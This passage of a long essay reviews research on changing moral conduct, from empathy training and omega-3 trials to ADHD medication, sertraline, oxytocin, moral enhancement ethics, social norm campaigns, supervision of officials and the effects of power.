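Someone may also accept a moral argument without being moved by it. Courses in empathy and compassion are meant to supply the missing feeling. Psychologists distinguish between recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and wanting to relieve that person's distress, which is compassion. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a swindler may be very good at recognising a widow's loneliness without wanting to relieve it.

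Empathy training usually combines explanation with role play and feedback. *The Efficacy of Empathy Training* (Teding van Berkhout and Malouff, 2016) pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants and found an effect of 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.51 after correcting for missing studies. This is large compared with almost anything else researchers have tried on people's social behaviour. Trials that used objective tests tended to find larger effects than those that relied on self-report, so the result is not due to trainees overrating themselves. But many trainees were students or health workers, and the tests measured empathy itself, such as how accurately people recognise feelings or how well they respond to someone in distress. The trials show that training can teach useful skills, such as a nurse acknowledging a patient's fear, but not that it makes people more likely to do other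 good things, such as returning a lost wallet.

In compassion meditation, people sit quietly and wish happiness first to someone they love, then to a stranger, and eventually to someone they dislike. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed randomised trials of this and other kinds of meditation in healthy adults. On average, meditation moderately increased prosocial feelings and behaviour. Compassion and empathy increased, but aggression, prejudice and the sense of connection with others did not change significantly. Compassion increased only in trials where the meditation teacher was a co-author of the published study, and only in comparison with people who did nothing or were on a waiting list, not with people who took another course.

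Both patterns suggest that expectations caused much of the reported improvement. People who have spent eight weeks on a compassion course know what the questionnaire is meant to measure, while people on a waiting list have no reason to report any change. A researcher who teaches the course may pass on her hopes to the class. She may also be a better teacher than an outside instructor working from a manual, in which case the benefit is real but hard to reproduce at scale.

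Other reviews are more favourable. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy* found effects of about 0.40 on self-reports and 0.45 on behaviour that researchers observed. The second figure matters more because it doesn't rely on questionnaires alone, but most of the trials compared meditators with people who received nothing. *Others in Mind* (2023) also found that mindfulness courses made people more prosocial, but it reported signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished and cautioned that the effect might be short-lived. Few trials have followed people long enough to tell whether it lasts.

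### Changing agreeableness

Agreeableness is the broad personality trait closest to a prosocial disposition. Agreeable people are considerate, trusting and slow to quarrel. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy, and found that personality traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. The largest change was that people became less anxious and moody, by 0.57 standard deviations. Agreeableness rose by only 0.15. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen treated person would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen untreated person about 54% of the time.

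The changes generally persisted in studies that followed people after treatment ended, and they lasted better than the effects of most of the childhood programmes. It is less clear that therapy gave people a character they had not had before. Depression makes many people irritable, and a patient who becomes pleasant again as it lifts may only have returned to normal. A return to normal would not make someone kind if they were unkind when well.

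Deliberate practice seems to matter more than good intentions. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2019) let 377 students choose weekly tasks related to the traits they wanted to change, such as paying a sincere compliment or holding a door open to become more agreeable. Students who completed more tasks over the 15 weeks changed more, and merely accepting tasks did not help. However, the students rated themselves, and those who finished their tasks may have been changing anyway. In the smartphone coaching trial by Stieger and colleagues, friends and relatives noticed at least some of the increases participants reported, and the gains were still there three months later.

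All these people had asked for help. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, found that people are less interested in becoming more honest, fair or compassionate than in becoming less anxious or more sociable. A programme that depends on volunteers will therefore miss many of the people whom others would most like to see take part.

### The gap between judgement and action

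Moral judgement and conduct are weakly related. In the 2019 experiment at Riverside, students who called factory-farmed meat unethical bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the other students. In 2017 the correlation between that opinion and the share of purchases with meat was −0.13.

**Bad measurement** accounts for some of this. A single answer on a seven-point scale and a few dozen card payments are crude measures of what someone believes and eats. Many of the "vegetarian" purchases were coffee or crisps. Random errors like these make correlations between individuals look weaker than they are. But they tend to cancel out in the average of a large group, and the averages also show a gap between belief and behaviour. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal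 meat recently.

Another explanation is **rationalisation**, the habit of deciding what we want and finding the reasons afterwards. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) treat the ordinary conduct of ethicists as a challenge to the view that explicit reasoning has much power over behaviour. The first Riverside experiment hints at rationalisation, since students who had read that they should give up luxuries for charity were less inclined to do so than students who had read about meat. But if people fitted their principles to their desires, ethicists who wanted to eat meat would have concluded that it was acceptable, and many ate it despite concluding that it was wrong. More plausibly, people rationalise exceptions ("it's only one dinner"), which lets them keep the principle.

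**Weak motivation** fits the evidence better. People may sincerely believe the conclusion but care about it less than about what they want to eat. If so, they should act on that belief more often when it is easy to. At Riverside in 2019, 54% of students said that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, 39% pledged anonymously to avoid it for a day, and 34% said they would avoid it almost entirely for a month. Making the issue more emotional should also change their conduct more than their opinions. The film changed opinions no more than reading and discussion did, but the students who saw it cut their meat purchases by more, although the numbers are too small to be sure of that difference.

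If people lacked only the habit of acting on their beliefs, a period of practice should bring their actions into line with those beliefs. *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, a randomised trial at a French university, asked students to pledge to eat less meat for a month. They ate less during the challenge and were still eating less three months later than at the start, but the comparison group had cut back by the same amount. The trial therefore detected no lasting benefit from a month of practice, although the study by Hudson and colleagues suggests that practice helps people who choose their own goal and keep working at it.

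Another reason, proposed by Schwitzgebel, is that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong still eats with colleagues who order it. A student in a discussion group may learn that several classmates are trying to give it up, and revise her idea of what is normal as well as what is right. If this is correct, moral argument will have little effect on people one at a time and much more when it reaches a whole group.

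### How argument can work slowly

The trials measure the average effect on listeners within weeks or months, but the best case for moral argument is that it may convert a few people completely while leaving almost everyone else's conduct unchanged. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He mainly wanted the prize, but his reading for the essay convinced him that somebody had to end the slave trade. Two years later he helped found the committee that campaigned against it, and in 1807 Parliament banned the trade. After that, even a ship's captain who had never considered the argument faced ruin if he carried slaves.

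A trial would almost certainly miss a reader like Clarkson. If an essay turns one reader in 5,000 into a campaigner, most experiments with a few hundred readers will include none, and the average effect will be close to zero. Ingrid Newkirk, co-founder of the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, says that Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* made her a vegetarian. Supporting a law also requires less of people than giving up meat. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters voted to require minimum living space for hens, pigs and calves, and most of them presumably ate meat. People whose moral opinions are too weak to change what they eat may still vote on them, and the resulting law applies to every egg sold in the state.

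History is weaker evidence than a trial, because we remember the arguments that won. Slave revolts, economic interests and party politics also helped to end slavery, and historians disagree about how much each contributed. Slavery had educated defenders too, and their books persuaded people. Argument can spread a bad cause in the same way as a good one, by persuading a few people first and then changing the law, so it may change people's conduct without improving it.

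## Drugs, nutrition and brain stimulation

Moral arguments and compassion courses only work on people who listen and make an effort. People only have to take a drug or food supplement, so it might help someone who means well but has a quick temper. Researchers have tested several such treatments on violent men and disruptive children, and others on healthy volunteers playing economic games.

### Omega-3 and diet

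The brain needs omega-3 fatty acids, which come mainly from fish, to build its cells. One of them is most concentrated in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their impulses, so a child who gets too little might be more impulsive. The idea that supplements could reduce antisocial behaviour came partly from an enrichment programme in Mauritius. Children who attended it between the ages of three and five committed fewer crimes as young adults, and the programme had given them about two extra portions of fish a week. It had also changed other things in their lives, so only trials of omega-3 itself could show whether the fish mattered.

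Raine and Saven (2026), in *Research Review*, pooled 25 such trials with 2,889 participants. The average participant was ten years old and took about 0.8 grams a day for 17 weeks. Defiance, rule-breaking and similar behaviour fell by 0.13 standard deviations, or by 0.14 when each laboratory counted only once. Raine and Saven convert this to an odds ratio of 0.78, which means the odds of antisocial behaviour fell by 22%. They describe it as a 22% reduction in probability, but a 40% probability would fall to about 34%, or by about one-seventh.

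Konkolÿ Thege, Robitaille and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Nutritional Interventions in Reducing Childhood/Youth Aggressive and Antisocial Behavior*, found almost the same effect, 0.15, but called it negligibly small. When they left out the measures at high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

The two reviews differ partly over how far to trust the trials. Raine and Saven rated 84% of them as good and found no link between a trial's quality and its result, whereas Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues found a smaller effect after removing the results they trusted least. The reviews also address different questions. An effect of 0.13 would be hard to notice in any one child, but Raine and Saven have in mind a cheap, safe addition to other treatment, such as one portion of salmon a week. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues also favour spending money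 on nutrition, largely because it improves general health.

Some details in Raine and Saven's analysis support the more sceptical reading. Daily doses ranged from 45 to 2,400 milligrams, yet larger doses worked no better. Longer courses worked less well than short ones, which is unexpected if omega-3 works by building up the brain. Later trials also found smaller effects, with a drop of about 0.14 per decade, which is as large as the average effect. Children taking medication showed no benefit, possibly because the medication had already improved their behaviour as much as omega-3 could.

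Only Raine's laboratory has checked whether any benefit lasts after people stop taking the supplements. Children in Mauritius were still better behaved six months later (d = 0.59), and so were young offenders in Singapore nine months later (d = 0.43). An American trial found a benefit at three months that was no longer significant at nine months, and trials with children in Singapore and Hong Kong found no lasting benefit. Other laboratories need to repeat this work before anyone can rely on it.

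Changing the whole diet, or giving a wide range of vitamins and minerals, appears to work better. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues found that such programmes reduced antisocial behaviour by 0.49 standard deviations in 13 studies and offending by 1.25 in two. The effect on offending is larger than almost any other in this field, but it comes from only 117 people. Excluding studies at high risk of bias made the effect on antisocial behaviour small and almost eliminated the effect on aggression. Trials of whole diets are especially open to bias because participants can see what they are eating.

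### ADHD medication

The best evidence that a drug can reduce crime comes from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which makes people restless, distractible and impulsive. Doctors usually treat it with stimulants such as methylphenidate. Researchers used Sweden's national registers of prescriptions and convictions to follow 25,656 patients from 2006 to 2009 and compare each person's convictions on and off medication. Conviction rates were 32% lower for men and 41% lower for women while they were taking medication.

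Comparing the same people on and off a drug removes the influence of genes and upbringing, which don't change. But other things may change when someone stops taking the drug. A man whose marriage is breaking up may start drinking, forget his tablets and get into a fight, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the fight to the missing tablets. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, point out this weakness and use a different method. They studied 148,581 Swedes newly diagnosed with ADHD and treated the day of diagnosis as the start of an imaginary trial. One group began medication within three months and stayed on it, and the other took none. They then weighted the records so that the two groups matched in age, education, other illnesses and previous convictions.

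Among those old enough to be prosecuted, the medicated group had 65 first convictions per 1,000 people per year and the unmedicated group had 76, a 13% reduction. When the researchers included repeat convictions, the reduction was 25%. If the drug caused the whole difference, about 90 people would have to take it for a year to prevent one first conviction. These smaller estimates are probably more accurate than the earlier ones, though people who agree to start treatment may still differ from those who don't in ways the registers don't record.

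Randomised trials have hardly tested whether ADHD medication affects reoffending. *A Remedy for Crime?* reviewed trials of the medication in prisoners and found only one study that reported reoffending, with 25 participants.

Even if the drugs reduce crime, they don't seem to cause a lasting improvement in people's dispositions. The first Swedish study could detect an effect only because people had more convictions when they were not taking the drug. Like the therapy in Chicago, the medication probably helps people stop and think, but only while they keep taking it.

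### Antidepressants for violent men

Impulsive and violent people tend to have low levels of a breakdown product of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Common antidepressants make more serotonin available, so they might calm people who lash out. Laboratory games gave some support to this idea. *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (Persson and Savulescu, 2012) describes an experiment in which people who took an antidepressant divided money more fairly in the Dictator Game. In another, people with experimentally lowered serotonin rejected more unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. Persson and Savulescu note that the rejections could mean that low serotonin makes people fairer or just more irritable. They could also mean that an antidepressant makes people easier to exploit.

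Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, tested the idea on actual violence. They recruited 630 impulsive men in New South Wales with at least two convictions for violence, and gave about half of them the antidepressant sertraline for a year and the rest identical placebo tablets. Neither the men nor the staff knew who was taking which. The researchers then looked up every man's convictions.

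| Offence | Sertraline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| Violence, within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Domestic violence, within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% |
| Domestic violence, within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% |

The trial found no clear effect of sertraline on its main outcome, violence within 12 months. The confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.75 to 1.34, so the drug may still have had a modest effect in either direction. By the end of the year, only about a quarter of the men were taking their tablets on most days. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effect of offering sertraline through a court or clinic, but weak evidence about the effect of taking it. Missed doses would not be a problem with a simulated drug in a brain emulation.

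University of Newcastle's *antidepressant could help tackle domestic violence* presents the trial as a possible new way forward because of the last two rows of the table. The difference was not statistically significant at 12 months. It was just significant at 24 months, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. About half of the domestic offences also counted as violent offences, and the rest were mainly breaches of protective orders or damage to property. Violence as a whole did not fall, so sertraline may have reduced the less serious domestic offences, or the difference may be due to chance. Settling this would require a new trial with domestic violence as its main outcome.

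The trial also shows why a placebo group matters. After 22 weeks, the men on sertraline had dropped about 18 points on a scale of impulsiveness, from about 85, and the men on placebo had dropped 19. In an earlier pilot study, men who all knew they were taking sertraline became less impulsive and angry. Butler and colleagues set up their trial partly because of that result.

Both groups may have improved partly because staff telephoned the men every week, saw them every month, ran a crisis line and sometimes went to court with them. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the placebo group with men who had left during the first four weeks, before the groups were formed. After adjustment for criminal records and mental health, the men on placebo averaged 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic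 ones over a year than the men who had left. But men who keep their appointments for months are probably more settled than men who leave in the first few weeks, so the support may explain only part of the difference.

### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mothers give birth and bond with their babies. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo before they played the Trust Game. Of the 29 men given oxytocin, 13 sent a stranger all their money, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. The experiment made oxytocin famous as a possible "trust drug", although the difference was only seven men.

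Later attempts to confirm the result mostly failed. In 2020 a team that included Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no overall effect on trust. A Belgian laboratory had earlier reviewed all its own oxytocin research, eight studies with 453 people. The results often differed from what the researchers expected, but only one of their five publications reported no effect. If other laboratories published as selectively, the literature would have made oxytocin look far more powerful than it is.

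Even the original result would not have shown that oxytocin makes people better. Trusting a stranger with money is different from being trustworthy, and more trust can make people easier to swindle. Persson and Savulescu cite a study in which people who behaved more trustworthily had higher oxytocin levels, but the researchers only measured the hormone, so oxytocin may not have caused the behaviour.

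### Brain stimulation

Researchers can also change how people behave in money games by passing a weak current through the scalp or disrupting part of the brain with magnetic pulses. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr used a current to increase activity in the right side of the prefrontal cortex. People then shared more money when the other player could punish them for being unfair, but less when the other player could not. The current had made them more responsive to the threat of punishment, so a trial that measured only behaviour under threat would have made the method look successful.

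In 2026, Jie Hu, Ruff and colleagues reported a more promising result. They applied alternating currents to the front and back of the brain to synchronize the two areas more closely, and the 44 participants became slightly more willing to give money to someone else. But the participants made these choices during the stimulation, so the experiment can't show whether they would be more generous a week later or outside the laboratory. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), by Brian Earp, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu, similarly criticizes earlier stimulation studies for using artificial tasks that reveal little about ordinary life.

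### The moral enhancement debate

Philosophers have debated since 2008 whether people should try to improve their morals biologically, which they call moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu, its best-known advocates, argue that modern dangers make it urgent. People evolved to care about their families and small groups, but they now have weapons that can kill millions and industries that change the global climate. Teaching has improved conduct only slowly in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. Persson and Savulescu think this is because moral skill, unlike the scientific knowledge that builds up in books, mostly dies with the person who has it, so every generation has to start again. They conclude that we should at least look for drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

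The comparison with science underrates older methods, because laws and institutions also preserve moral progress. People born after the ban on the slave trade, for example, benefit from it without having to repeat the campaign. Persson and Savulescu are right that teaching has weak effects on individuals, but so far the biological methods are no stronger. They concede that moral enhancement worthy of the name is practically impossible at present.

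The philosopher John Harris objects that a person who can't choose to do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are naturally kind and find cruelty unthinkable, yet nobody regards them as less free. They argue that a drug that gave others the same motives would leave them just as free. This seems a good answer if people choose to take the drug, but it is less reassuring if a government decides who takes it and which motives count as moral.

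A more practical objection is that the methods are too imprecise. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu argue that simply increasing a trait such as empathy is an unreliable way to make someone better. Counsellors who feel too much of their clients' pain can burn out and become worse at helping. Empathy can also misdirect help, since people will send money for one sick girl they have read about while ignoring a cut in hospital funding that will kill more children. A good person has to know when to act on a feeling and when to set it aside, so a useful treatment would have to improve that judgement, and no known drug does. Savulescu helped to write this criticism even though he supports moral enhancement.

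Critics also worry about favouritism towards one's own group. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could worsen conflict between groups. Soldiers who would do anything for each other may be more dangerous to the other side. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments by Carsten De Dreu's team that suggest a similar risk. People who had inhaled oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of another race than if the person was of their own. Race made no such difference among people given a placebo. Oxytocin also made players cooperate more with their own group and less with rival groups when this protected their own side.

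These experiments used the same kind of nasal spray as the original trust study, so critics should not rely on them too heavily. But the objection has other support. Groups that cooperate most among themselves tend to cooperate least with outsiders, and competition with another group makes members contribute more to their own. If the objection is right, a drug strong enough to help with climate change could also make wars more likely, and one with an effect as small as omega-3's would do little good or harm.

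Fabiano adds that a mistake might be hard to reverse. Someone who takes a drug that changes what he cares about will use his new values to decide whether to stop taking it. If the drug has made him fanatically loyal, he may see no reason to stop. Fabiano still favours moral enhancement, provided its developers try to balance a person's virtues instead of maximising one trait.

### A population that chooses its own values

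Anders Sandberg and Fabiano built the simulation in *Moral Enhancement* to explore what might happen if such drugs worked and anybody could buy them. Its agents are the ones described earlier, each with one weight on its own benefit and another on other people's. The standard version has 100 agents and runs for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten two-person games with random partners, then checks how satisfied other agents are and moves its weights part of the way towards those of a more satisfied one. An agent's weights also have a 1% chance of changing at random, which represents people who experiment.

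Left alone, the population became either almost entirely prosocial, with agents wanting both players to gain, or almost entirely what Sandberg and Fabiano call sadomasochistic, with agents wanting both players to lose. The second state can last because the agents judge success by their own weights. If two prosocial agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 each gain 10 points, each agent's satisfaction is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 10) = 10. If two agents with weights of −0.5 and −0.5 each *lose* 10 points, each agent's satisfaction is also (−0.5 × −10) + (−0.5 × −10) = 10, so they have no reason to copy anyone else.

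Real people can't live on satisfaction alone, so Sandberg and Fabiano added a poverty threshold. After each round, they removed the agents with the lowest actual benefits and replaced them with typical humans, who are mostly selfish or mildly prosocial. When they removed the bottom 5%, the destructive state almost always collapsed and only the prosocial one remained stable. When they removed about 1%, the population became an unstable mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents. The results were much the same in most of the games and whether agents copied celebrities, neighbours or strangers.

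Sandberg and Fabiano suspect that the realistic figure for a rich country is below 5% and may be below 1%, because few people there die of poverty. On their assumptions, letting people choose their values freely would probably produce the unstable mixture. But when agents could change only how selfish or prosocial they were, the population stayed fairly prosocial even with a very low threshold. This suggests that which changes are available may matter more than how many people make them.

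The simulation is too simple to forecast what a real society would do. Its agents know each other's values perfectly but have no memory or reputation, so cheats can't become known. They also don't belong to groups, so the model can't test the critics' main worry. Sandberg and Fabiano discuss another model, by Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, in which cooperation could evolve only together with hostility to outsiders. If that model is right, a population that had made itself kind to everyone would lose to any neighbour that was kind only to its own members.

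## Norms, company, supervision and power

Drugs, therapy and moral teaching are attempts to change the person, and they assume that a person's honesty or kindness carries over from one situation to another. In the 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested that assumption by giving about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with little apparent risk of being caught. In one test, they secretly copied the children's exam answers, then returned the papers with an answer key and let the children mark their own. In another, a box of puzzles contained a coin that a child could pocket.

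Hartshorne and May found in 1928 that a child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat in a different one, with correlations between different kinds of dishonesty averaging about 0.23. They concluded that honesty is less a trait than a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

### One act and the average of many

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used findings like these to argue that most people don't have virtues in the traditional sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, they accepted that people have stable traits within narrow situations but doubted that most people behave consistently across different ones.

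Defenders of character reply that one act is a poor measure of a person, as one question is of a student's mathematics. A headache or a tempting coin may affect a single act, but these influences tend to cancel out over many. If single tests correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k tests correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.23, the averages of two sets of five tests correlate at 0.60, and those of two sets of 25 at 0.88. Hartshorne and May's own data on helpfulness fit this pattern. Single tests correlated with each other at only about 0.20, but a child's total over five tests correlated at 0.61 with his reputation among teachers and classmates.

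So it is reasonable to call one child more honest than another, but this tells us little about what either will do next. By the same arithmetic, even a perfect record of a child's average honesty would correlate at no more than √0.23 = 0.48 with his behaviour in a single new test. An employer can accept that uncertainty if small lapses average out over a year, but it is too much for someone about to give one person, or one AI, control over something irreplaceable, because one bad act would be enough to lose it. The formula also assumes that the new test resembles the old ones.

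Modern studies with money games find more consistency when the games are alike. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 358 people played seven games in which they could not build a reputation and nobody could punish them. Their choices correlated strongly across the games, and one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. But all seven games involved roughly the same choice between keeping money and letting someone else have it.

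*Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* compared people's choices in 15 more varied games. People who shared money also tended to donate to charity, trust strangers and repay trust. People who paid to punish others also tended to reject unfair offers. Most correlations between these two groups of choices were absent or negative, so generous people were no more likely than stingy people to pay to punish a cheat.

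### Changing what classmates approve of

If the situation matters this much, changing it might achieve more than changing people one at a time. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) studied 56 American schools with 24,191 students. They mapped each school's social network, then ran a campaign in a randomly chosen set of the schools to change what students regarded as normal. In each of these, they picked 20 to 32 students at random and encouraged them to take a public stand against conflict.

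The researchers first reported that the campaign reduced disciplinary reports of conflict by 30% over the year. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) lowered the figure to 25% in *Correction*, mainly because they had divided a statistically adjusted effect by an unadjusted average for the comparison schools. They noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant.

The results on how the campaign spread are more informative. The researchers picked the campaigners at random, so some schools' groups included more of the students others paid most attention to. Conflict fell further in those schools, and students exposed to these influential campaigners disapproved of conflict more. In *Empowering Adolescents to Transform Schools*, Alan and Kubilay (2024) deliberately chose well-connected older students to teach a course to younger ones, and disciplinary incidents fell among both the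 student-teachers and their friends.

A campaign like this can work without making anyone kinder. A girl who stops mocking a classmate because her friends no longer laugh may start again at a school where mockery is popular. If the most admired students are violent, the same peer pressure makes behaviour worse.

### Mixing hostile groups

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of those in authority. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested this after the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians out of the Mosul area. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the Islamic State. Mousa organised two-month football leagues in two northern Iraqi cities and gave each Christian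 team three extra players, who were Christians on some teams and Muslims on others. The Islamic State had displaced these Muslims too.

Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more willing to join a mixed team next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Mousa argues that this was more than old teammates staying together, because 15% of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslim players. On the other teams, though, habit may explain much of the difference.

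The goodwill did not spread far beyond the league. Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and invited them all to a mixed dinner with dancing. Players could also give a dollar either to a Christian organisation or to a charity that helped people of both religions. On all three measures, players from mixed teams behaved much like the others. They were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours either. Some of these tests were harder than casting a vote, since going to Mosul meant paying for petrol and, for many players, was frightening. But that doesn't explain the charity result, because players gave the same dollar whichever charity they chose.

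Other experiments have the same limitation. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) pooled 41 experiments with 39,623 participants. The researchers had all publicly registered their main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Contact alone improved relations between groups by 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. An earlier review that did not require registration had found 0.39. In experiments that measured both, contact improved relations with the other group as a whole by 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations less than it improved outcomes that included people the participants had met. Only a handful of experiments allow that comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

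Long, close contact between groups did not reliably change attitudes. In a Norwegian experiment, men and women shared rooms during an eight-week military boot camp. The men held more egalitarian views afterwards, but not six months later. In an Indian factory, working alongside Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes towards them only where the work required constant coordination, even though mixed teams were less productive at those tasks. Perhaps people revise their opinion of a group only when they have to rely on someone from it.

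*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments that tested contact and many other methods. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, but it ranged from 0.61 in the smallest fifth of the studies to 0.19 in the largest. Extending the trend to a study of unlimited size gives an effect close to zero. Three-quarters of the studies tested brief, cheap treatments, and only 7% of the outcomes measured were behaviour.

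Whole societies sometimes change far more. Between 1984 and 2016, Americans' average rating of gay people on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) rose from 31 to 61, or 1.09 standard deviations. This was not an experiment, so nobody knows exactly what caused the change. It may have been so large because people's friends were changing their minds too, while someone who leaves a workshop goes back to friends whose attitudes haven't changed.

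### Do nudges work?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing its price, for example by making people organ donors unless they object. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for unpublished failures. The average fell to 0.04 overall, and from 0.32 to 0.00 for nudges towards prosocial behaviour. Using only the most precise result from each study, they estimated the prosocial effect at 0.05, with an interval that reached 0.27, so a modest benefit remains possible.

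Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such corrections assume the true effects lie symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the reported effects are positive, so under that assumption researchers must have left many harmful nudges unpublished. But the same pattern would appear with few results missing if most nudges do almost nothing, a few work well and hardly any backfire. The data don't show which explanation is right. By Replication Index's own method, the nudges that worked in the intended direction had an average effect of 0.37. This is a fair criticism of the claim that nudges never work, but it is less helpful to someone designing a new nudge, who doesn't know in advance whether it will succeed.

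*RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) largely avoids the problem of selective publication by using every trial that two large American government "nudge units" had run, whether or not it succeeded. In these 126 trials, with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. Trials published in academic journals averaged 8.7 points, and selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Research on behaviour-change programmes in general shows a similar pattern. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses on health, money and sustainability and found an average effect of 0.17, or 0.06 after correction.

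Messages about how most people behave are a cheap way to imitate the school campaigns, which relied on disapproval from popular classmates, but they seem to have even less effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of such messages about health, and their small average effect disappeared after correction.

People's susceptibility to a nudge also depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review. A well-placed form may therefore help a forgetful person make a donation they already wanted to make, but it gives a thief no reason to stop stealing.

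### Officials without supervision

Parking records of United Nations diplomats in New York show how public officials behave when nobody can punish them. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 a year each, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally left more tickets unpaid. After the city began taking official number plates away from offenders, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%.

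All these diplomats had immunity and so the same temptation to break the rules. Some resisted it for years, presumably because they had brought the habit of obeying such rules from home. The others went on breaking the rules until the city threatened to take their license plates. For the city's purposes, enforcement was quicker and more reliable than waiting for everyone to acquire the habit of obeying, but it worked only while the city kept enforcing the rules.

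The prospect of an election has a similar effect on Brazilian mayors, who can serve only two terms in a row. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used random government audits to find that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since voters had already chosen the second-term mayors twice. Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in an experiment on road-building in 608 Indonesian villages by randomly choosing which villages to tell that auditors would certainly check their project. This warning cut the share of missing money by about 8 percentage points.

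### Power

Power weakens supervision and increases what a person can gain by behaving badly. Most people form their character under the supervision of parents, teachers and bosses, and a few later gain enough power that nobody can stop them. Their behavior then is the closest human test of whether a disposition lasts when people face temptations unlike any they faced while forming it.

The most famous experiment on power is weak evidence. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and within days some of the guards were humiliating the prisoners. Records later showed that the experimenters had coached the guards to be tough. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. A smaller claim, that holding an expansive "power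 pose" for a few minutes alters people's hormones and makes them take more risks, also failed when Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the original experiment with 200 people. Those who held the pose felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking did not change.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) instead gave people real power over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group as a whole. Leaders took more when they had more followers or more ways to enrich themselves. Because the researchers assigned each leader's power, the result can't be due to greedy people seeking office, as it might be with mayors. In a second study, people who had scored as more honest took less at first, but power still had a corrupting effect on them.

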